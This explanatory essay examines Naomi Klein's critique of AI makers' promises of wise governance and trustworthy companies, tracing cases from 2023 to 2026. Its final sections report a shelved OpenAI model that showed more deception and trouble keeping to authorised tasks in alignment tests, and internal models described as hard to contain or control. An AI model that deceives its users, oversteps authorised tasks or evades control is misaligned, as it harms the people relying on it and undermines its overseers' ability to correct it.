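# Naomi Klein on AI, wise governance and trust in tech companies

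## Klein's work up to the essay of May 2023

Naomi Klein is a Canadian writer whose books, including *No Logo*, *The Shock Doctrine* and *This Changes Everything*, deal with the power of large companies and its effects on politics and the natural world. In the spring of 2023 she turned to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code after training on very large collections of human work. In her essay *AI machines aren’t ‘hallucinating’. But their makers are*, published in the Guardian on 8 May, Klein (2023) accused the people who build and sell these systems of making false promises about them.

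One of those promises is wise governance, the idea that officials using AI will make better, evidence-based policy. Another is that the public can trust the AI companies, including both the tech giants (Google, Microsoft, Meta) and newer firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Klein rejected both promises with an argument she had been developing since 2007. She thinks that what becomes of a crisis or an invention depends on who holds the money and the power.

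### From disaster capitalism to the "Screen New Deal"

In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), Klein argued against the belief that free markets spread around the world by democratic choice. In her account, a war, a coup or a natural disaster leaves people disoriented, and while they are busy coping, governments and companies push through privatisation and deregulation that they would have fought in normal times. She traced the idea to the economist Milton Friedman and his colleagues at the University of Chicago, and followed it from Pinochet's Chile in 1973 to occupied Iraq, where, during a civil war, the authorities unveiled a law opening the country's oil reserves to Shell and BP.

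The extract on 49th Shelf's *The Shock Doctrine* page gives a smaller case, New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Repairs to the levees and the power grid were slow, but within 19 months, with most of the city's poor residents still away, privately run charter schools had almost completely replaced the public school system. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was delighted, while public school teachers called it "an educational land grab". Klein uses the term "disaster capitalism" for such raids on public services combined with the treatment of disasters as business opportunities.

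Reviewers disagreed about how much deliberate planning she had read into events. The Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote in the New York Times that the case against these policies was even stronger than the one she made, but that she oversimplified in many places. Shashi Tharoor, in the Washington Post, thought her too ready to see conspiracies where others would see confusion and greed. Johan Norberg of the libertarian Cato Institute attacked particular cases. He argued that the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 stalled market reform in China for years, whereas Klein had written that it cleared the way. These are real weaknesses in the book as history, but its core thesis requires no conspiracy, only people with a plan ready when disaster strikes and a public in no state to argue.

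Klein saw the same thing happening in the Covid-19 pandemic, this time to the benefit of technology companies. Her article *Screen New Deal*, published in The Intercept on 8 May 2020, opens with a briefing by Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Cuomo had asked Eric Schmidt to lead a commission on life in the state after Covid. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, still held more than $5.3 billion in shares of its parent company, Alphabet. The commission's first priorities were to be telehealth, remote learning and broadband. A day earlier, Cuomo had announced a partnership with the Gates Foundation to rethink schooling.

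The article's best evidence is the timing of Schmidt's proposals. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress. In May 2019 the commission prepared a presentation on why China was pulling ahead, and a privacy group later obtained the slides through a freedom of information request. They listed Chinese firms' authority to clear regulatory barriers quickly, and described surveillance as one of the "first-and-best customers" for AI. In late February 2020 Schmidt called in the New York Times for "unprecedented partnerships between government and industry" and far more public research money, so that America would not lose to China. He did not mention protecting Americans' health. Weeks later, with New York in lockdown, he asked in the Wall Street Journal for massive government investment in cloud platforms and 5G and a faster move to remote learning,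 this time presenting them as lessons of the virus. Klein called this a rebranding exercise.

The sequence shows that the demands came before the emergency, but not that they were wrong or that Schmidt was insincere. Someone who thought in February that the country needed better networks had every reason to think so in April. Klein granted that technology had a key part to play in public health, but she objected over control and cost. She asked whether the public should own the networks if public money paid for them, and whether the internet should be a nonprofit utility. The federal government was leaving states and cities short of funds, so she expected spending on technology to come out of the budget for teachers and nurses.

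In Democracy Now!'s *Screen New Deal*, an interview from the same month, Klein made another point that anticipates her later case about AI in government. She thought well-staffed health services deserved much of the credit for containing the virus in countries that were being praised for their tracking apps. Workers in these services telephoned people and asked what they would need to stay at home.

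Her forecast of a permanent "no-touch future" was too strong, since American children went back to their classrooms. She carried forward the political half of the article. She wrote that democracy was the greatest obstacle to Schmidt's vision, and gave examples from just before the pandemic: the long controversy over Alphabet's "smart city" on the Toronto waterfront, the local opposition that made Amazon drop its plans for a New York headquarters, and the Google workers who refused to build surveillance tools with military uses.

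### Spring 2023

The Guardian essay appeared three years to the day after the Intercept article, in the middle of a commercial race over AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success reportedly set off a "code red" at Google, and Fortune (2023) described Google moving fast to keep up with a start-up that had just received $10 billion from Microsoft. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February. A factual error in the demonstration cost Alphabet $100 billion in market value, Fortune (2023) reported that July. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reports that two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried in March to stop the launch, and that Microsoft ethicists had warned ten months earlier that a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. Both companies went ahead. In April, SiliconANGLE's *Google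 employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) relayed similar complaints from people working on Bard. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers, as Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023) reported.

### Who is hallucinating?

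Chatbots sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which the industry calls "hallucinations". Klein gave the example of a bot that, when asked to define something that does not exist, returns a convincing definition with invented footnotes. She quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, admitting that nobody had solved the problem. She agreed, and asked why anyone would call the errors hallucinations when "algorithmic junk" or "glitches" would do.

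Klein argued that hallucinating is something minds do, so when AI's promoters call its errors hallucinations, they admit a fault but also suggest that they are creating a mind. She called this "feeding the sector's most cherished mythology", in a passage that Romero (2023) singled out in *AI's Greatest Lie*. She wrote that the people seeing things that are not there are the chief executives and their admirers. "Hallucination" in her essay therefore means a false belief about AI's benefits that its makers hold or promote. She examined four such beliefs, which *Klein on the climate crisis and AIs role* (2023) lists as climate, governance, trust in tech corporations and release from drudgery.

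A letter to the Guardian objected that this attack on the word was ideological and oversimplified the technology. The objection is partly right about the word, because the technical term is older than the marketing of chatbots. Computer-vision researchers were writing of "hallucinating" faces around 2000, when they meant software that filled in missing detail in blurred pictures. Klein's substitutes are also misleading. A glitch is a malfunction, but a language model that produces a false sentence has not malfunctioned. It predicts likely text by the same process whether the sentence turns out true or false. For that reason, some critics who dislike "hallucination" as much as Klein does have proposed "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to truth. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) surveys that dispute and the complaint that "hallucination" makes plain errors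 sound like an amusing quirk.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects readers. They gave American adults seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about AI, in versions that did or did not describe it in human terms. For example, one version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether its effect on society is good. Across 718 usable responses, the wording made little or no difference. A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did shift, which shows that the study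 could detect a change after a single sitting.

The experiment did not test the word "hallucination" on its own or show what years of exposure might do. Still, it is evidence against any strong claim that vocabulary alone sways the public. It also suggests that a text's explicit message influences people more than its metaphors do, and most of Klein's essay concerns explicit messages, the promises that companies make.

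So the letter damages Klein's opening but not her main argument. Even if the industry adopted "hallucination" out of innocent habit, it would still be an open question whether AI will make governments wise or whether its makers deserve trust. Klein bases her answers to both on incentives and ownership. They don't depend on the technology being simple, or even bad.

### The cover story

Klein next asked what purpose the hopeful stories serve, and hypothesized that they are a cover story for what may prove to be the largest theft in history. A promise to cure disease or end poverty makes the taking look like a gift. Bjarnason (2023), in *AI machines aren’t ‘hallucinating’. But their makers are*, quotes her description of "the wealthiest companies in history unilaterally seizing the sum total of human knowledge". She was referring to training data, the text, images and other material from which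 a model learns. Companies had gathered it from writers, artists and ordinary users without asking, locked it inside products they own, and were aiming many of those products at the same people's livelihoods.

The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the reversal that precedes it, because people who hallucinate believe what they see, while people with a cover story know what they are hiding. The essay's subtitle describes tech executives as "kidding themselves", yet Klein also wrote that the companies must know there is a strong case that they are committing theft. Tharoor's complaint about *The Shock Doctrine* also applies here, because Klein offers little evidence of what any executive privately thinks. A weaker reading, which concerns only the effects of the promises, needs less evidence. Sincere or not, the promises make it easier for a company to take the material and harder for anyone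 to object.

The word "theft" is also contested. In Bowdoin College's *Grand Theft AI?* the economist Zorina Khan argues that ChatGPT is not a copyright pirate. She also notes that many authors, musicians and publishers allege catastrophic harm, and that a $1.5 billion class action was offering compensation. The judge in that case, which was against Anthropic, had ruled that training a model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not.

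In 2026 a graphic circulated online showing an AI-generated exchange in which Klein tells Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company is strip-mining human creativity. Klein disowned the quotation in Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026), though she said she had at first thought the words were her own because she had said very similar things.

### "Disruption"

Klein argues that companies expect to get away with a theft on that scale by following a routine that Silicon Valley calls "disruption". A company moves into an area where the law is unclear, declares that the old rules don't cover its new technology, and warns that regulation would only help China. Meanwhile it signs up users as fast as it can. By the time courts and legislators have assessed the damage, so many people rely on the product that nobody in authority wants to undo it.

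Her main example is Google Street View, for which she drew on Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Google sent out cars to photograph public roads and the fronts of people's homes without asking the residents. By the time the privacy lawsuits arrived, Street View was a convenient service already on everyone's devices, and few courts outside Germany were willing to step in. Klein argued that AI companies were now taking people's words, pictures and songs in the same way.

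The pattern clearly resembles the shock doctrine, and the warning about China is the same one Klein had found in Schmidt's slides. But the shock doctrine starts with a catastrophe, usually one that the beneficiaries did not cause. In "disruption", the company causes the shock itself by launching a product, and the public is more delighted than afraid.

The Anthropic case is a fairly good test of the idea. A court acted and the sum was large, so lawmakers and judges do not always give up. But the company paid only after it had built its business, and the settlement left its models in place. Klein would say that a company can treat such a payment as a cost of being first.

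### A different economic order

Klein still thought generative AI could benefit humanity and other species by assisting research and performing tedious tasks, if it operated within a very different economic and social order, one designed to meet human needs and protect the planet. ArnoldIT's *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (2023) took her to mean that AI could help end poverty and eliminate disease in such a society. She described the present system as built to extract as much wealth and profit as possible, and thought that under it AI was "much more likely to become a fearsome tool of further dispossession and despoilation".

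Her arguments about government and about the companies both depend on this concession. She has already allowed that an AI system might work well, so showing that one does would not refute her. Public benefit on a large scale, with ownership and incentives unchanged, would count against her. Because she wrote "more likely", one or two scandals or good projects would not settle the matter.

Klein's concession also leaves unclear how different the economic order would have to be, and a reader could take her to mean that capitalism would have to end. In her 2020 article she was more modest, raising questions about publicly owned networks and democratic oversight of publicly funded technology. If changes of that size are enough, what AI does for the public depends on rules and contracts that governments can already write.

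## AI and wise governance, 2023 to 2026

### The promise

The promise of wise governance assumes that governments make bad policy largely because they know too little. Klein took her version of it from a paper by the Centre for Public Impact, a not-for-profit foundation set up by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies and governments. The foundation's purpose was to help public officials perform better. The paper described a future in which officials would use AI to see patterns of need and design programmes based on evidence. BCG consultants Patel, Manetti and colleagues used almost the same words in *AI Brings Science to the Art of Policymaking*, an article written during the pandemic. They argued that sensing need, developing programmes, forecasting outcomes and analysing results "fall squarely in AI's sweet spot".

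In the Australian state of Victoria, software that tracked symptoms reported in hospitals helped officials identify six public health concerns within four months. New Orleans used AI to station ambulances closer to where people needed them, and took care that the algorithm didn't repeat the slow service poor neighbourhoods had received.

Klein's other source was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief whose pandemic proposals she had attacked in 2020. Schmidt had told the Atlantic that the world's biggest problems, including climate change and "human organizations", were all really hard, so he always wanted people to be smarter. Fortune (2016) had already quoted him promising that AI "genuinely makes us all smarter", rich and poor alike.

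### Klein's answer

Klein began by questioning whether ignorance explains cruel or ineffective policies. She thinks politicians who starve public hospitals of money during a pandemic, or decline to build public housing while tents fill the parks, understand the harm they cause. They also know who will pay for their next campaign, and who will fund a rival if they defy their donors. If that knowledge drives their decisions, better evidence won't change them. *Links #3* (2023) reproduces a passage in which she made the same argument about climate policy, pointing out that experts "heavy with PhDs and Nobel prizes" have been telling governments for decades to cut emissions.

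Patel and colleagues, the BCG consultants, partly conceded Klein's point when they wrote that the processes meant to bring the public into policymaking are often most accessible to lobbyists and others with private interests. But on the stage at which legislators adopt a policy, which they called "historically political", they said only that legislators with AI's insights would make better-informed decisions. Klein has the stronger argument on this point, because more information does not reduce lobbyists' access.

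She also thought it telling that consultancies were so quick to promote the idea. Governments hire these firms to find savings, often by cutting jobs, and AI systems that promise efficiency give the firms something new to sell. Consultancies are still promoting it. According to the Centre for Public Impact's summary, BCG, its foundation and the software company Salesforce declare in *Trust Imperative 5.0* that the challenge is no longer whether governments should use AI. The accounting and consulting firm EY warns governments that "the cost of inaction grows daily". McKinsey's *How can the public sector meet the AI moment?* urges officials to act but admits that many enterprises have adopted AI without yet seeing meaningful results.

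A seller's interest is only a reason to check the claim. The consultants also give AI a rather modest role. Patel and colleagues attribute 10 percent of a project's success to algorithms, 20 percent to the surrounding technology and 70 percent to people and processes, though consultancies sell advice about people and processes.

### Information or will

Klein's rebuttal holds for some bad policies but not others. Sometimes officials fail to act because they don't know a fact, which is a failure of information. In other cases they know it but don't act because they would lose money, votes or the support of someone powerful, which is a failure of will.

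Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country pays a heating benefit of £1,000 a year to 100,000 households from a fixed budget of £100 million. An AI system compares tax and housing records and finds 20,000 more eligible households that never claimed. Paying them in full would cost another £20 million. If the finance ministry refuses, the welfare minister can cut everyone's payment to about £833, tighten the rules until 20,000 households drop out, or not tell the newly found households that they are eligible. The government now knows who is missing out, but a better AI model wouldn't settle whether anyone raises the £20 million.

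If the law entitles every eligible household to payment and the budget grows with the claims, the same discovery is worth £20 million a year to people who need it, because the legislature already decided to pay them when it passed the law. The New Orleans ambulances are a similar case, since nobody was lobbying against faster response. Knowledge can also increase the pressure to act. A minister who could once plead ignorance now has a list of 20,000 names, and if the number becomes public, journalists and the opposition will have it too. But a government determined to save money could use the same match to look for people to remove.

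*Old Challenge in the New Era* (2025), a paper from Britain's Productivity Institute, cites estimates that 28 percent of government systems depend on unacceptably outdated technology and that only 9 percent of major IT upgrades have a high likelihood of success. It traces such failures largely to institutions where the political need to avoid blame outweighs learning from mistakes and setting priorities by evidence. This extends Klein's argument about failures of will, because officials with no corporate backer may still have reasons to ignore what they know.

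### What governments did with it

In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, announced a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", as The City (2024) reported. Journalists from The City and The Markup tested it the following spring. The bot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and, as VICE recounts, advised landlords how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city kept the bot running and added a warning to double-check its answers.

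The bot stayed online for almost two more years. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, and late that month he called it "functionally unusable" and singled it out as a way to save around half a million dollars. Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested the cut to him. The bot is now offline. It reportedly cost more than $600,000 to build, according to Futurism's *Fight City Hall*.

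The bot accounted for a small part of the spending on MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services on which New York had spent more than $100 million, with a request for $81 million more. The New York City Comptroller (2025) recommended a full review of whether to continue, change or end the programme, and the technology office running it disagreed. The wrong answers were an information failure, but the city left them up after journalists had reported them because it lacked the will to act. It took an election, a budget gap and persistent reporting to change that.

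By July, Mamdani's government had begun to embrace AI, though he avoids it personally (McDonough, 2026, *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*). In August, McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) described the state comptroller's finding that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI. Two days later, Mamdani announced what the NYC Mayor's Office called the country's broadest moratorium on generative AI in schools (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026).

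Britain ran larger and more careful trials. From October to December 2024 the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which drafts, summarises and searches inside office software. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but people are poor judges of time saved. The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff over the same months and also watched some of them do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than colleagues without it, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made it more productive. Neither trial tested the promise of wise governance, which is that ministers would choose better policies.

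In the United States in 2025, the Trump administration decided to cut the government before it used AI to help choose the cuts. President Trump had created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led informally by Elon Musk, to shrink the federal government. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs wrote a program that used a language model to identify "munchable" contracts, meaning ones the department could cancel. The model was given only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued some contracts at $34 million that were worth as little as $35,000, and it marked more than 2,000 as munchable. DOGE also planned an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes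 that plan and adds that few savings had materialised. DOGE set out to eliminate rules without waiting for evidence about which ones worked, so this case fits Klein's argument best.

Australia's case involved Deloitte, one of the consultancies whose enthusiasm for AI Klein had mentioned in 2023. Deloitte reviewed the computer system that penalises unemployed Australians who miss their obligations, and the employment department published the review in mid-2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. The recommendations stayed the same, which may mean that they were sound or that they had never depended much on the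 evidence.

### Can AI help people agree?

A controlled 2024 experiment supports the promise more strongly than any of these cases. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, writing in Science, built a system to mediate between people who disagree about politics. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a British policy question. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised it and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together after the discussion. Another test with 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

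The models were already old when the paper came out, and newer ones would probably write better statements. But the system did not check facts, and no group had to divide money or take anything away from anyone. A larger exercise followed in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025, when nearly 8,000 residents proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future and Google's AI helped sort the results. The exercise gave local leaders a clearer account of what residents agreed on but did not oblige them to act on it.

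Virginia Eubanks, who writes about automation in public services, thinks that this line of work misunderstands politics. Schneier and Sanders's *Rewiring Democracy* describes democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions. In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, Eubanks (2025) replied that this assumes disagreements disappear once everyone has good data, when people's interests often conflict. People also form their preferences by arguing and governing together, she wrote, so a system that merely collects them would miss much of what democracy does. Her first objection is close to Klein's, but Klein writes as if the right policies were known and money kept them from being adopted. The conflicts Eubanks describes would remain even if nobody were buying influence.

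### How far the optimists agree with Klein

Schneier and Sanders are the best opponents for Klein because they accept much of her account. They call DOGE's use of AI an exercise in consolidating power and blame the aims of the people in charge. They suggest that a different administration could have used the same tools to offer translation across government services, or to do a first review of the documents in disability claims, where about 30,000 Americans a year die waiting for a decision. A willing government lacks the time and staff for these tasks, and AI could plausibly make up some of the shortage.

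They set two requirements: voters must elect leaders who act in the public interest, and government must be open about how it uses AI, with independent inspectors and legally enforceable rules. Their book also calls for public alternatives to corporate AI, resistance to authoritarian uses, careful weighing of social effects, and social movements that defend democracy. Klein could endorse nearly all of this. The proposals resemble the different social order under which she said AI might do good, but they are set out as steps a legislature could take.

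Klein disagrees with Schneier and Sanders mainly over whether the technology can be separated from its owners. Schneier and Sanders insist that it can, and warn the American left that treating the two as inseparable is unilateral disarmament. The first reader to comment on Schneier's blog asked how anyone would separate the two. For now, a government that wants the most capable models must mostly rent them from a few companies. But it can run an open model on its own computers, which would often be good enough for translating forms or sorting documents. So Schneier and Sanders are right about many everyday services. Klein's objection still applies where a government depends on the latest model and cannot easily change supplier.

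Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus on institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society feels the effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so the next question is how to make testing faster without making it unsafe. In *Between Hype and Reality*, Chu (2026) makes a similar point about city halls, where AI's progress is only as strong as the workers and operations that support it.

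All this supports Klein's view that a lack of intelligence is rarely what holds government back. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with her about what does. They mostly describe slow or badly designed organisations, which the people inside can redesign. Klein describes officials who serve someone other than the public and may not want a redesign. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who focus on limiting AI adoption and protecting existing structures. That criticism only partly applies to Klein, who wants limits but has spent her career attacking existing structures.

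### Governments as customers

By 2026 Klein was arguing less about whether AI could inform governments and more about what AI companies were selling them. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she said that the companies had built vast capacity that had no market, and that governments had become "marks", the targets of a con. In her view, governments buy faulty products because they fear being left behind. The consultants' language supports her point about fear, at least, since Patel and colleagues closed their article by telling governments to embrace AI responsibly "or they can fall behind".

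She applied the argument to the armed forces in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2026), a podcast episode recorded that February. The Pentagon had just put Google's Gemini on a platform for its staff and was adding Grok, from Musk's company xAI. Klein called such contracts a "bailout" for firms whose customers, she said, didn't even want to use AI to write shopping lists.

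Many people do want AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. Businesses also pay for it. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion by the end of 2025, and Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, reported a rate of $14 billion in the month of the podcast. The Pentagon's July 2025 AI agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth at most $200 million each, or $800 million in total. That is about 4 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, far too little for a bailout.

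Klein also made a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. She said that individuals pay far less than the service costs to provide, and that businesses aren't seeing the promised efficiencies. The companies have been spending much more on data centres than they earn, and Global Government Forum's *From adoption to disruption* (2026) cites a study in which 95 percent of private organisations were getting little return on AI. But fast-growing revenue from businesses suggests that many of them now find AI worth the price.

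Klein's word "glitchy" fits AI much less well than it did. On the podcast she said that AI's hallucinations weren't getting better. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, on the equations of fluid flow. On a test made of real freelance projects, the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026. Its work on most of the projects still fell short, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between work that is easy to verify and work that is open-ended. Expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for them. Policymaking is among the most open-ended kinds of work, so officials still have good reason to check what AI gives them, but New York's chatbot no longer fairly represents the technology.

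If DOGE's program had read every contract in full and valued each one correctly, it would have helped make the same cuts more efficiently. The complaint about glitches is therefore a weaker form of Klein's argument than the one she gave in October 2026. She said in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* that after fifty years of governments handing public functions to contractors, "the very last stage is the outsourcing of thinking, of intelligence itself".

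The Australian review fits that description closely. A department paid a consultancy to review its welfare system, the consultancy used a model for part of the work, and a university researcher found the mistakes. The British business department is a counterexample. It bought the same kind of product, had its own analysts evaluate it, and published a result unfavourable to the seller. It is hard to call a government that keeps such analysts a mark. But an efficiency drive can easily remove them, and as models improve, finding the models' errors will take more expertise.

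## Trust in the AI companies, 2023 to 2026

A government that cannot find a model's errors has to trust the company that made the model. Klein argued in her 2023 essay that nobody should trust these companies, and she began with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. When asked whether the rush to release chatbots worried him, Altman said that it did, but that he hoped it would all work out. He thought the "better angels" among his fellow chief executives would win.

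Klein replied that Google had already fired most of the employees who had published critical papers about AI or complained of racism and sexual harassment at work. Others had quit in alarm, most recently Geoffrey Hinton. She thought Google did what was best for the shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet, who didn't want to miss a boom that competitors had already joined. She concluded that people can profit from damaging the world without wanting to destroy it.

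### Checking Klein's examples

Hinton's departure supports Klein less directly than she suggested. When the New York Times reported it, he complained on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticise Google. He said he had left to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". But he had also told the Times that Google had been careful about releasing its systems until Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, and that the companies might now be in a race nobody could stop. That account is close to Klein's own explanation.

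The best-known of the dismissed critics is Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's team on AI ethics. In 2020 she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, such as their energy use and biases. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her.

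Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described, and that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted in reviewing it. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Even on Google's account, the company had a large stake in language models and tried to stop its own researchers from publishing a paper critical of them, and Gebru's employment there ended soon afterward.

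Klein also cited a survey of AI researchers as putting the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 percent. The research group AI Impacts ran that survey in 2022 and asked the question in several ways. The median answer was 5 percent when it asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 10 percent when it asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, a question that only about 160 people answered. Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number. Different people answered each version, and their answers are rough guesses.

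*My Cover Story in Jacobin* gives a common variant, that nearly half the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance. In a larger survey in 2023, the median was again 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Even 5 percent would support Klein's argument almost as well, since few people would trust a company that sold a product with those odds. But the survey measured researchers' opinions, and she still had to show that shareholders make executives ignore them.

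Alphabet is an awkward example here. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes that together give them a majority of the vote, so outside investors can't force them to join a race. If Google put speed before caution, its founders allowed it. Klein's argument therefore has to be based on a broader idea of incentives than shareholder pressure, and the history of OpenAI is an example.

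### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing, so it created a subsidiary in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to humanity.

On 17 November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave the public few details. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also held stakes in OpenAI that they would soon be able to sell. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the employees stay, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left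 the board.

Ilya Sutskever, one of those directors, left the company in May 2024, as did Jan Leike. The two had led its work on controlling very capable AI. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune (2026) notes that much of the public had seen the fight over Altman as an internal corporate story, and that public opposition to data centres had barely begun to attract notice when Sutskever and Leike left.

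In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, looked into the plan, and in May 2025 the company decided to leave the nonprofit in control. The reorganisation completed in October 2025 removed the cap on investors' profits and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the business and the power to appoint its directors. Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

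The nonprofit structure prevented the complete loss of nonprofit control, but only because public officials with legal authority over charities enforced it. Elon Musk, a co-founder, tried to enforce the original mission through a private lawsuit, which reached trial in Oakland in 2026. *More and more, and everyone loses* (Wachspress, 2026) describes a visit to the protests on the fifth day, when there were more cameras than protesters.

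### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue if directors neglect that balance, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has endangered people can't sue on those grounds.

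The founders added another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the design lets them choose a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

The trust is not publicly known to have stopped a model, a contract or an investment. It may have influenced decisions in private, and the trustees may not need to overrule a board they helped choose. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, which was not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would help nobody while competitors went ahead. Klein had attributed to Google the same fear of missing the race.

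Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The Superintelligence Racket*, from In These Times, describes the sale as the largest public offering of shares ever and puts the banks' fees at $550 million. Anthropic now answers to investors who may have bought the shares only for the return, and the trust has not yet faced them in a public dispute.

### Restraint and lapses in 2026

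In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the model was substantially better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given defenders about two months to prepare.

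OpenAI gave up more. Reuters reported in September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have been tempted to release the model anyway, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

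In September, the companies' leaders also published essays, including "We must pace the frontier" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Until the other companies agree, a company gives up little by calling for the whole industry to control its speed, so shelving a model is better evidence of restraint.

Axios reported on 24 November, in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and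 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right about that, so a company deserves only limited credit for not releasing a model it still uses.

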